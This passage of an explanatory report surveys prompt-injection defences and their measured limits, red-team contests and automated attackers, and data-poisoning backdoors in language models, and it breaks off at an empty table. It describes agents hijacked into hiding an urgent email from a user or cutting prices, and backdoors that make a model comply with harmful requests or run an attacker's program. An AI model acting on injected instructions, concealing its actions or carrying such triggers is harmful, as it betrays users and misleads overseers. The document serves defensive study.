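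This would also explain why the newest GPT-3 model did worst in the tests by Perez and Ribeiro, if it was better at following instructions of every kind. The tests covered only five models, which also differed in other ways, so this explanation is uncertain.

### Is it like SQL injection?

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases. To look up a customer, a shop's website might take the name a visitor types and paste it into a command in SQL, the language most databases use. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead, the database may run it as part of the command.

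Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the name separately. The database's parser, the component that works out what a command means, reads only the command. The name then fills the blank as a plain value, so the database never treats it as an instruction, whatever characters it contains.

In September 2022, Willison hoped that OpenAI might offer something similar, with one field for the instruction and another for the data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had two such fields and was still vulnerable to injection. By April 2023, Willison had concluded that this separation was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with current language models. Separate fields give little protection if their contents end up in one sequence and no parser keeps them apart.

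The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has also become more pessimistic. In 2023 it said that prompt injection might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future" (Malwarebytes, *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC*, 2025). In December 2025 it published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, a technical director, warns that the comparison is dangerous. He argues that a language model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions, because it only predicts the next token. Defences such as training a model to prioritise instructions are attempts to add that distinction to a technology that lacks it. He therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

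David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", an established term for a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. In the company help assistant, the customer has no right to read internal files, but the assistant does, and the customer's email may get it to send them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so developers should expect some attacks to succeed and use ordinary software to limit the damage. For example, an assistant should not have access to privileged tools while it reads email from strangers. A language model may be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

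His worry comes partly from the history of SQL injection, which became public in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL without protection. Programmers changed their habits only after a decade of breaches, and companies are now building language models into most kinds of software.

Prompt injection has the same underlying cause as SQL injection, but the fix for SQL injection does not carry over. A model could learn to separate instructions from data by predicting tokens, as it learns to tell French from English. But a learned distinction is a tendency that can fail on inputs unlike those in training, whereas a parser's distinction follows from how the program works and holds for every input.

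A database can store a name without interpreting it, but the help assistant has to interpret the customer's email, and the employee may well want it to do what the customer asks. Even if every token were correctly labeled with its author, the model would still have to judge whether to act on each sentence.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges, including programs from strangers. They tried to teach models to prioritize instructions by source, with the developer's system message first, then the user's messages, then text from tools such as web search. OpenAI's later gpt-oss models use a more detailed version of this order.

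A model that ignored every instruction below the top level would be useless. If the system message sets up a car salesman bot, the bot should agree when a customer asks it to speak Spanish but refuse when the customer tells it to sell a car for a dollar. The training examples therefore have to teach both responses.

For compatible instructions, Wallace and colleagues split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different levels. They then trained the model to write the poem it would have written for the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction, or to refuse if that was impossible.

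To get examples of injections for web search, they trained a second model to write them and rewarded it when it confused the original model. This resembles adversarial training for image classifiers.

They applied the method to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT's free version at the time, and compared it with a copy trained the same way but without these examples. Resistance to attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Resistance to kinds of attack left out of the training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than web search, improved by up to 34%. Only describing the order of priority in the system message worked much less well. The main drawback was that the trained model more often refused harmless requests that looked like attacks in two tests designed to provoke such refusals.

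The gain on attacks left out of training is the best evidence that the model had learned something more general than a list of forbidden phrases. But nothing in the software enforces the order of priority among instructions, and Wallace and colleagues expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks. They also simplified the hardest part of the problem by treating every instruction found through browsing or tools as hostile. An assistant that followed this rule exactly could not carry out a reasonable request that a customer sent by email.

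OpenAI later used the method in GPT-4o mini. Published versions have not become much more detailed since. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes five levels. It reports that no earlier published method had more than three or four, and that none made the training penalty depend on how serious a violation is.

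### Structured queries

StruQ, which Chen, Piet and colleagues proposed two months before the instruction hierarchy, is closer to a parameterised query. It has only two levels, the prompt and the data, which the application must supply separately. Ordinary software then joins them, using reserved tokens to mark where each part begins, and deletes these markers from the data so an outsider can't forge them. The software enforces this rule much as a parser would, but the model still receives one sequence and has to learn what the markers mean.

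To do this, they changed instruction tuning. They left half of the training examples unchanged. In the other half, whenever an example included data for the instruction to work on, they inserted a second, randomly chosen instruction into that data and kept the original answer as the correct one. The inserted instructions came from the same collection as the real ones and were just as harmless, so the model couldn't learn to recognise attacks by their wording and had to rely on where an instruction appeared.

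Chen, Piet and colleagues tested this on 208 short tasks with two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. Without a defence, the strongest hand-written injection succeeded in 96% of tasks on both models. A warning in the prompt lowered the rate only to 83% with Llama-7B. With StruQ, no hand-written attack succeeded in more than 2% of tasks on either model, and the quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. Attacks found by an automated search using the models' gradients still succeeded against StruQ in 58% of tasks with Llama-7B and 56% with Mistral-7B.

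An overlapping team traced this weakness to the training objective. In the notation of Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, x is an input that contains an injection, y_w is the answer to the real instruction and y_l is the answer that the attacker wants. StruQ minimises

L = −log p(y_w | x)

which raises the probability of the right answer. For an image classifier with ten labels this would be enough. If the right label gets 99%, only 1% is left for all the wrong ones. But a language model can write an enormous number of different answers, and each of them usually has a tiny probability. Training can multiply the probability of the right one many times over and take almost nothing from y_l.

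SecAlign therefore trains on both answers, with a method that developers already used to teach models which of two responses people prefer. It minimises

L = −log σ(β log r_w − β log r_l)

Here r_w is the probability of the right answer under the model being trained, divided by its probability under a frozen copy from before the training, and r_l is the same ratio for the attacker's answer. σ is the logistic function, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in the ratios. Both ratios start at 1, which gives a loss of 0.69. If the logarithm of r_l then falls to −30 while r_w stays the same, the loss drops to about 0.05. Training therefore directly rewards the model for making the attacker's answer less likely, which StruQ did not do.

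The next table gives the share of the 208 tasks in which the strongest automated attack succeeded. The attacker had full access to each model, including the defended versions.

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

This is a large improvement against an attacker who knows far more than someone writing a hostile web page usually would. It is also rather surprising, because SecAlign trains only on simple, fixed injections, and Mądry and colleagues had found that image classifiers trained against a weak attack could have no resistance to a stronger one. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues would have liked to generate new attacks throughout training, as Mądry and colleagues did, but estimated that this would take thousands of hours of processor time even for a small set of examples.

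The low rates don't prove that the models are safe, because automated searches over text are weak. Only adaptive tests by other people can show how reliable these rates are. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues say that SecAlign can't achieve complete security and should be used with other defenses.

One smaller test suggests that SecAlign training only partly teaches a model to separate instructions from data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was asked to rewrite sentences more clearly, and the sentences were themselves instructions. In a manual check of 50 answers, the undefended model had treated the sentence as text to rewrite in 16% of cases, and the SecAlign version in 52%.

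A model trained to ignore injected instructions can also learn to ignore the user's. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, applied SecAlign to larger models that work as agents. SecAlign's training examples had always placed the injection at the end of the data, so the models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In some agent tasks, that was the user's own request, and the model returned an empty answer. On AgentDojo, a collection of agent tasks, Llama-3.3-70B completed 59.8% without a defence and only 15.5% after training with injections at the end. No attack on the trained model succeeded, but this security has little value when the model so often fails to act on the user's request.

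When they put about half of the injections at the beginning of the data instead, the model completed 84.5% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded in 1.9% of the test cases. They present this as a first step rather than a solution. It also relies on the application to label every piece of text correctly, and users can unintentionally cause it to mislabel text. Greshake and colleagues had already described an attack in which people copy text from a website, along with hostile instructions added to it, and paste both into their own message. The application would label those instructions as the user's.

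## The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena: measuring how often agents are hijacked

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that text on a web page could redirect a commercial chatbot, but they did not measure how often this would work. Companies have since given language models access to email accounts, code repositories and whole desktops, so buyers now have good reason to ask how often such attacks succeed. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, set out to measure this with a three-week public contest called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The contest offered $40,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and government AI institutes in the UK and the US.

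Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded in 8,648 of them, or 3.2%. Security researchers call this kind of exercise red teaming, which means attacking a system to help its defenders.

### What the participants had to do

In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent works on an ordinary task, and the attacker writes one part of the material the agent reads. Eighteen scenarios involve agents that call tools in areas such as shopping, healthcare or home automation, 15 involve coding agents, and 8 involve agents that operate a computer through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The attacker's text might be in a product review, a comment in a code file or an advertisement beside a booking form.

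The harmful actions resemble the agent's normal work. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and must use it to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit that message from its summary. Email assistants routinely mark messages as read, so this action would not look suspicious in a log, and the user would miss the deadline.

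Participants knew more than most real attackers would. They saw the whole conversation until their text came in, some of the tools the agent had used, and the exact action they had to cause. They could also read the agent's response, revise their text and try again. Someone who sends a hostile email to a company rarely knows what its assistant can do or what an employee has just asked it. But the contest was harder than real life in one respect, because the attack had to work within a single turn (one response by the agent, which could include several tool calls).

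### Harm that the user does not notice

To succeed, participants usually had to make the agent take the harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. Dziemian and colleagues added the second condition because users tend to read only that answer. Most agents display a log of their tool calls, but the logs are too long and complicated for people to check in practice.

Two automatic judges decided whether an attempt had succeeded. The tool judge compared the agent's actions with the target action. The prompt judge scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, which always included concealment and sometimes included whether the agent misled the user about its actions. It approved an attempt only if every score was above 7, a threshold the organisers chose from experience with earlier contests and did not tune on the new data. Both judges had to approve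 in 32 scenarios, while the tool judge decided alone in seven and the prompt judge in two.

Because of the concealment rule, the published rates are lower than the rates at which agents did something harmful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those cases also satisfied the prompt judge, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of harmful actions satisfied the judge and the published rate was 0.5%, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. In the cases that failed the prompt judge, an attentive user might notice something odd, but only after the agent had acted.

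### Results by model and by scenario

Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of attempts, followed by two smaller models from the same family, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%). They succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of attempts. But participants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The final results exclude four other scenarios from a trial round.

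Tool-calling agents were hijacked most often, in 4.82% of attempts, compared with 3.13% for computer-use agents and 2.51% for coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have looked more like the models' safety training because they started from real transcripts of coding agents. Some models did not follow this order. Gemini 2.5 Pro was especially weak at computer use, where 16.2% of attempts succeeded.

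More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between models' scores on a hard science test and the success rate of attacks against them was −0.31, which is weak and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on the test, but attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The organisers conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's ability.

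Meta entered SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to ignore injected instructions. The Claude and GPT families were hijacked notably less often than all the other models, including SecAlign-70B. The comparison does not isolate the effect of SecAlign training, because the models differ in many other ways.

To make the comparison fairer, the organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different people, but a few skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes. Most models also ran without "thinking", the extended reasoning that many models can do before they answer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Haiku 4.5 ran with it.

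### An upper bound for whom?

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in the real world, because participants could see so much, including the conversation. They would presumably have done worse without seeing it.

However, the success rate per attempt also depends on how good the attempts are, and the contest's average includes beginners' first tries. The organisers later took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model and ran them against all 13. They succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 2.5% of cases, five times the rate in the contest, and against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba, in 53%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a different Gray Swan test, in which a single strong attack succeeded against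 Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The success rate of an attacker with proven attacks can therefore be far above the contest's "upper bound".

In the same rerun, none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. But the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against every other model, at rates between 44% and 81%. A developer who tests a new model only with attacks that worked on an easy target may therefore measure a low success rate even if the model is vulnerable to other attacks.

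### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 0.2% and k at 15, this gives 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, reports measured rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for at least one success within 15. These measurements come from a benchmark that Gray Swan and its partners built after the Arena, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks selected because they had worked on several models.

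Anthropic does not explain why the second figure is 2.0% rather than 3.0%. Rounding accounts for some of the gap, since "0.2%" could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, but even a rate of 0.15% would give 2.2% over 15 independent attempts.

The more important reason is probably that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks could succeed in only one of the 28 scenarios. For the average success rate to be 0.2%, each attempt at that scenario would have to succeed 5.6% of the time. The chance of at least one success in fifteen attempts would then be 58%, or 2.1% when averaged over all 28 scenarios, which is very close to the published figure. Extra attempts add little because they can't succeed in the impossible scenarios and are often redundant in the easy one, where an earlier attempt has already worked. The real distribution is surely less extreme, but any mixture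 of easy and hard scenarios pulls the result below what the formula predicts.

The gap tends to be larger for models that fail more often and for longer series of attempts:

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Success if independent | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
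| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

Another test in the Opus 5 card shows this clustering directly. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 computer-use scenarios, or 2,800 in all. About 15 succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, we would expect at least one success in about nine of the 14 scenarios.

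So the formula exaggerates the danger to any one agent on any one task. But the expected number of successes across many agents is the number of attempts multiplied by the average success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. If 10,000 agents read a hostile page and the average rate is 0.2%, about 20 of them will follow its instructions. Anthropic similarly notes that a single text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. Repeated attempts against one company are riskier for the attacker because someone may notice them.

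Participants in the Arena kept finding successful attacks. For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until the contest ended.

### Newer models on a fixed set of attacks

The benchmark in the Opus 5 card also allows a comparison between companies. These are the shares in which an attacker succeeded at least once within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
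|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested the Claude models without additional safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may add some. If they do, the table understates Anthropic's lead. But Anthropic ran the test and published the result itself. Gray Swan had also given companies the Arena attacks on their own models to help them improve, so newer models may have learned from similar attacks.

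The leading models have changed since then. In September 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on this benchmark, and it released another generation in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Other developers have also adopted Gray Swan's tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a new open model, lists the Arena among the outside tests the company commissioned before release.

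Fixed sets of attacks quickly become less useful as tests, however. Anthropic has stopped reporting results on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Those scores could mean that the models had become very secure in general, or only against the attacks in that set.

### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In their developers' own tests, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks defeated all 12, with success rates above 90% against most of them.

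Two of the defences work only through the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. When Nasr and colleagues tested them with ready-made attacks from AgentDojo, success rates were as low as 1%. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, which rely on training, were also among the 12 defences, so their low published rates were a poor guide to how they would fare against a determined attacker.

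The team also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants. Participants found a successful attack in every scenario, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none.

These rates are not directly comparable with the Arena's 0.5%, so they don't show that the defences made matters worse. An adaptive attacker makes many attempts at each test case, so a rate of 95% is closer to the share of scenarios in which an attack eventually succeeds than to the share of single attempts that succeed. Nasr and colleagues also deliberately gave their attackers a great deal of computing power, to find out whether a defence could fail at all rather than how much computing power it would take to defeat it. In some tests, the attacker had full access to the model. They also warn against ranking the 12 defences by these results, because they tested them on different tasks.

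A company might object that its real attackers lack both the time and the equipment. Nasr and colleagues answer that a defence isn't secure in the cryptographic sense if attackers can break it in a day on a cluster of ordinary processors. Such a defence may well protect a help assistant whose secrets are worth little, but its inventors should not call it robust.

As with the broken image defences, testers can only learn how strong a defence is by using attacks designed for it, with enough resources behind them. With language models, they also need to recruit skilled people. Nasr and colleagues think that testing in this field has gone backwards. Many researchers who propose a defence for language models reuse an old list of attacks or run a general-purpose search without adapting it, although image researchers had already learned from their broken defences not to do this.

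### With and without safeguards

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 includes tests in which attackers refine their methods. It also distinguishes the bare model from the product people use, which adds other software, including safeguards. One safeguard is a probe that checks the result of each tool call for injected instructions before the model acts on it. Another is a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls before they run. Anthropic calls the two together "auto mode".

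The next table gives success rates by attempts and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All models ran with thinking. The safeguards are probes in the first two rows and auto mode in the third.

| Setting | Opus 4.8, model only | Opus 5, model only | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 7.03% (23) | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
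| Computer use: 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 7.14% (7) | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |
| Browser: 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 31.5% (81) | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |

Opus 5 does far better than its predecessor in all three settings, and the safeguards reduce the rates further. The zero in the last column is the combined result of the model and auto mode. It attracted press attention, including an article in The Decoder headlined *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of the 129 browser scenarios. With auto mode, even the older Opus 4.8 failed in only one, so most of the credit for the zero should go to the surrounding software.

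Zero failures in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a small remaining risk. If auto mode failed in 2.3% of all scenarios of this kind, a random sample of 129 would still contain no failures about 5% of the time. This calculation also assumes the same kind of attackers. Anthropic says professional red-teamers produced the attacks but does not say that they designed them to get past auto mode, as the results of Nasr and colleagues suggest they should.

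The coding test has a similar limitation. Its attacker is Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through practice. Shade practised on the same 40 scenarios, but against earlier models, before Anthropic used it to test Opus 5. The test is therefore stronger than a list of old attacks but weaker than one in which the attacker practises on the target model. However, Anthropic describes its tests as deliberately permissive towards attackers in other ways, because real attackers seldom know the exact task in advance or get 200 attempts at it.

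A model that resists hijacking well in one setting may do poorly in another. Claude Mythos 5 had one of the lowest hijacking rates on the Gray Swan benchmark and failed in 0.45% of coding attempts, but it failed in 29.7% in the browser test without safeguards. VentureBeat reported a similar contrast for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In one coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company choosing a model for its help assistant therefore needs the rate measured with the tools and safeguards the assistant will use.

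Thinking doesn't have a consistent effect either. It lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% of attempts in coding, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

### Automated attackers and GPT-Red

Human red teams are slow and expensive, and they can't produce enough attacks to train a model on. Developers have therefore tried to automate red teaming, but indirect prompt injection was a difficult case. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the attacker's goal can be anything the user did not want, even just an answer in a different language. No single grader can recognise success for every such goal, and without a grader an automated attacker can't learn which attacks work.

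OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker for the company's browser agent. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) introduces a more general attacker, a language model that the company trained to attack other models and keeps for internal use. Each training scenario defines what the attacker controls, such as the body of an email or part of a file, and what counts as a success, so training does not require a universal grader.

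GPT-Red trained against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. It earned a reward for causing a failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting while still completing the user's task. This is close to the adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues proposed for image classifiers, which the developers of SecAlign had considered too expensive for their models. OpenAI used as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs.

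OpenAI built a copy of the Arena to compare GPT-Red with human red-teamers in attacks on GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. The human figure looks rather low, since participants in the original contest beat even the most robust model in 35% of scenarios. OpenAI may have given its human attackers fewer attempts or applied stricter rules. Still, 84% is a very high rate against GPT-5.1, which did comparatively well in the Arena, and is further evidence that stronger attackers can exceed the contest's success rates.

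GPT-Red also worked outside the laboratory, against an AI agent running a vending machine that the company Andon Labs had supplied to OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards are in testing.

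OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's direct prompt injections now succeed 0.05% of the time against the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports more than 97% accuracy on several of its own tests of indirect injection, with no loss of ordinary capabilities.

GPT-5.6 Sol barely improved on GPT-5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, about 60 times the rate for GPT-Red's direct injections. The two tests differ in several ways, including that the Gray Swan test uses indirect injections and was run by a competitor. But the most likely explanation for the gap is that GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red and learned to resist that particular attacker better than others. Image classifiers trained against a one-step attack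 had the same weakness. These results support OpenAI's plan to keep using human and outside red teams alongside GPT-Red.

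## Training data poisoning: the 250-document experiment

The owner of a help assistant can delete a hostile email, a false passage in its document collection or a false note in its memory, and the model itself is unharmed. Deleting a poisoned document after the model has trained on it doesn't repair the model.

Much of the early research on backdoors, which stay hidden until their trigger appears, used image classifiers.

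### A sticker on a stop sign

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who pays another firm to train an image classifier or downloads one already trained. The customer tests it on pictures the trainer has never seen and rejects it if it mislabels too many. A dishonest trainer therefore needs a classifier that does well on ordinary pictures and fails only on those containing a trigger the trainer has chosen.

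They first tested the attack on handwritten digits, using one or a few bright pixels in a corner as the trigger. The poisoned network gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of the digits with the trigger. Its error rate on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on unpoisoned data.

The researchers then poisoned a network that recognises American traffic signs, using a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network misclassified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. On signs without stickers, its average accuracy was between 87% and 90%, depending on the sticker used in training, compared with 90% for an unpoisoned network. When the researchers put a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

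Retraining weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. After further training on clean pictures of Swedish signs, the poisoned network labelled 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly and 61.6% of those with the trigger. For a network that had not been poisoned, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%.

The same trigger works on any picture, whereas an attacker making adversarial examples usually has to search for a new alteration for each picture. The customer's accuracy test can't reveal the backdoor because none of the test pictures contain the trigger.

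This threat model gives the attacker a lot of power, since the trainer controls the whole process. Gu and colleagues measured the poison as a share of the training set and found that 10% was enough. Later researchers working on language models used much smaller shares, such as 0.1%, but still assumed that success depended on the share.

### Seventy-two poisoned models

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested this assumption. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, studied pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to continue text from a very large collection. They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for making good use of a computing budget. The larger models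 were therefore also trained on much more clean text.

The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. These averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table gives this total as a share of all training tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
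| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models in total.

The planted behaviour was harmless, as the model was only supposed to write nonsense after the trigger and otherwise continue text normally. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining. Many harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code, only become measurable after further training.

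They measured nonsense by its perplexity, which shows how hard a text is to predict:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p_t )

Here T is the number of tokens in the text and p_t is the probability of token t given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Random tokens are hard to predict, so nonsense has a high perplexity. Each model continued 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and the attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity by more than 50. An average doesn't show what share of the continuations turned into nonsense, so this measure is not an attack success rate.

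The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and succeeded at every size with 250, where the increase at the end of training was above 200.

The timing also suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters. In Anthropic's charts of the results, models with 500 poisoned documents began to write nonsense after 20% to 25% of their training, and models with 250 began after 45% to 75%. By then, both groups had seen roughly 100 to 190 poisoned documents. The smallest model needed the most, although its training data contained the highest share of poisoned documents.

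The team tested only three document counts, so 250 is not an exact threshold. The real threshold for this behaviour probably lies between 100 and 250 and varies a little between models.

### Why a fixed number changes the threat model

Suppose an attacker needs a fixed share r of the training tokens. For a model with P parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, the number of poisoned documents is

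N = r × 20P / t

where t is the number of tokens per document. If r is 0.1% and t is 1,680, the attacker needs about 7,100 documents for the model with 600 million parameters and about 155,000 for the one with 13 billion. The attack gets harder in proportion to the size of the model, so a developer who collects more data also becomes safer. In the experiment, however, 250 documents were enough for both models.

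If this pattern holds, adding training data does not protect a model against poisoning. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because larger training sets draw on more sources, which gives an attacker more places to plant text.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may explain why 20 times as much clean text doesn't dilute the poison. Another likely reason is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the model's response to it.

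Damage to a model's general quality, by contrast, depends on the share of the training text that is poisoned. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted various shares of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and the length of training. Clean text dilutes this kind of damage, so a percentage is still the right measure for an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything.

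### Other behaviours and later stages of training

Souly and colleagues checked their result with a second behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German after the trigger. They continued pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data mixtures containing 0.1% to 5% poison. The attack success rate, here the share of continuations that switched language, again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on.

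They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In this test, the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. They fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

where n is the total number of training examples and b is the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 34 out of 100,000. The number hardly changes, while the share falls from 3% to 0.03%. Other formulas might fit equally well, so it is only a summary of the range they tested.

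The number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the amount of clean data changes, but it can change with other training settings. In a fine-tuning test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack to succeed 80% of the time rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers made each training step 16 times smaller.

An attacker also needs a different kind of access to poison fine-tuning data. Anyone can publish a web page that might end up in pretraining data, but fine-tuning examples often come from contractors. Souly and colleagues note that few people have studied how easily an attacker could become one.

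### Larger models and harmful actions

The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues at that scale, or whether it holds for more complex behaviours such as writing insecure code. Earlier research found such behaviours harder to plant than nonsense output.

A follow-up from October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026), tested a much more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an agent run an attacker's program. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data, then used three stages of clean training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. They tried two kinds of trigger: ordinary text that can occur in a user's own request, and a rare string that the attacker must place in something the agent reads.

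The table gives the share of test prompts in which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded, with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned.

| Parameters | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
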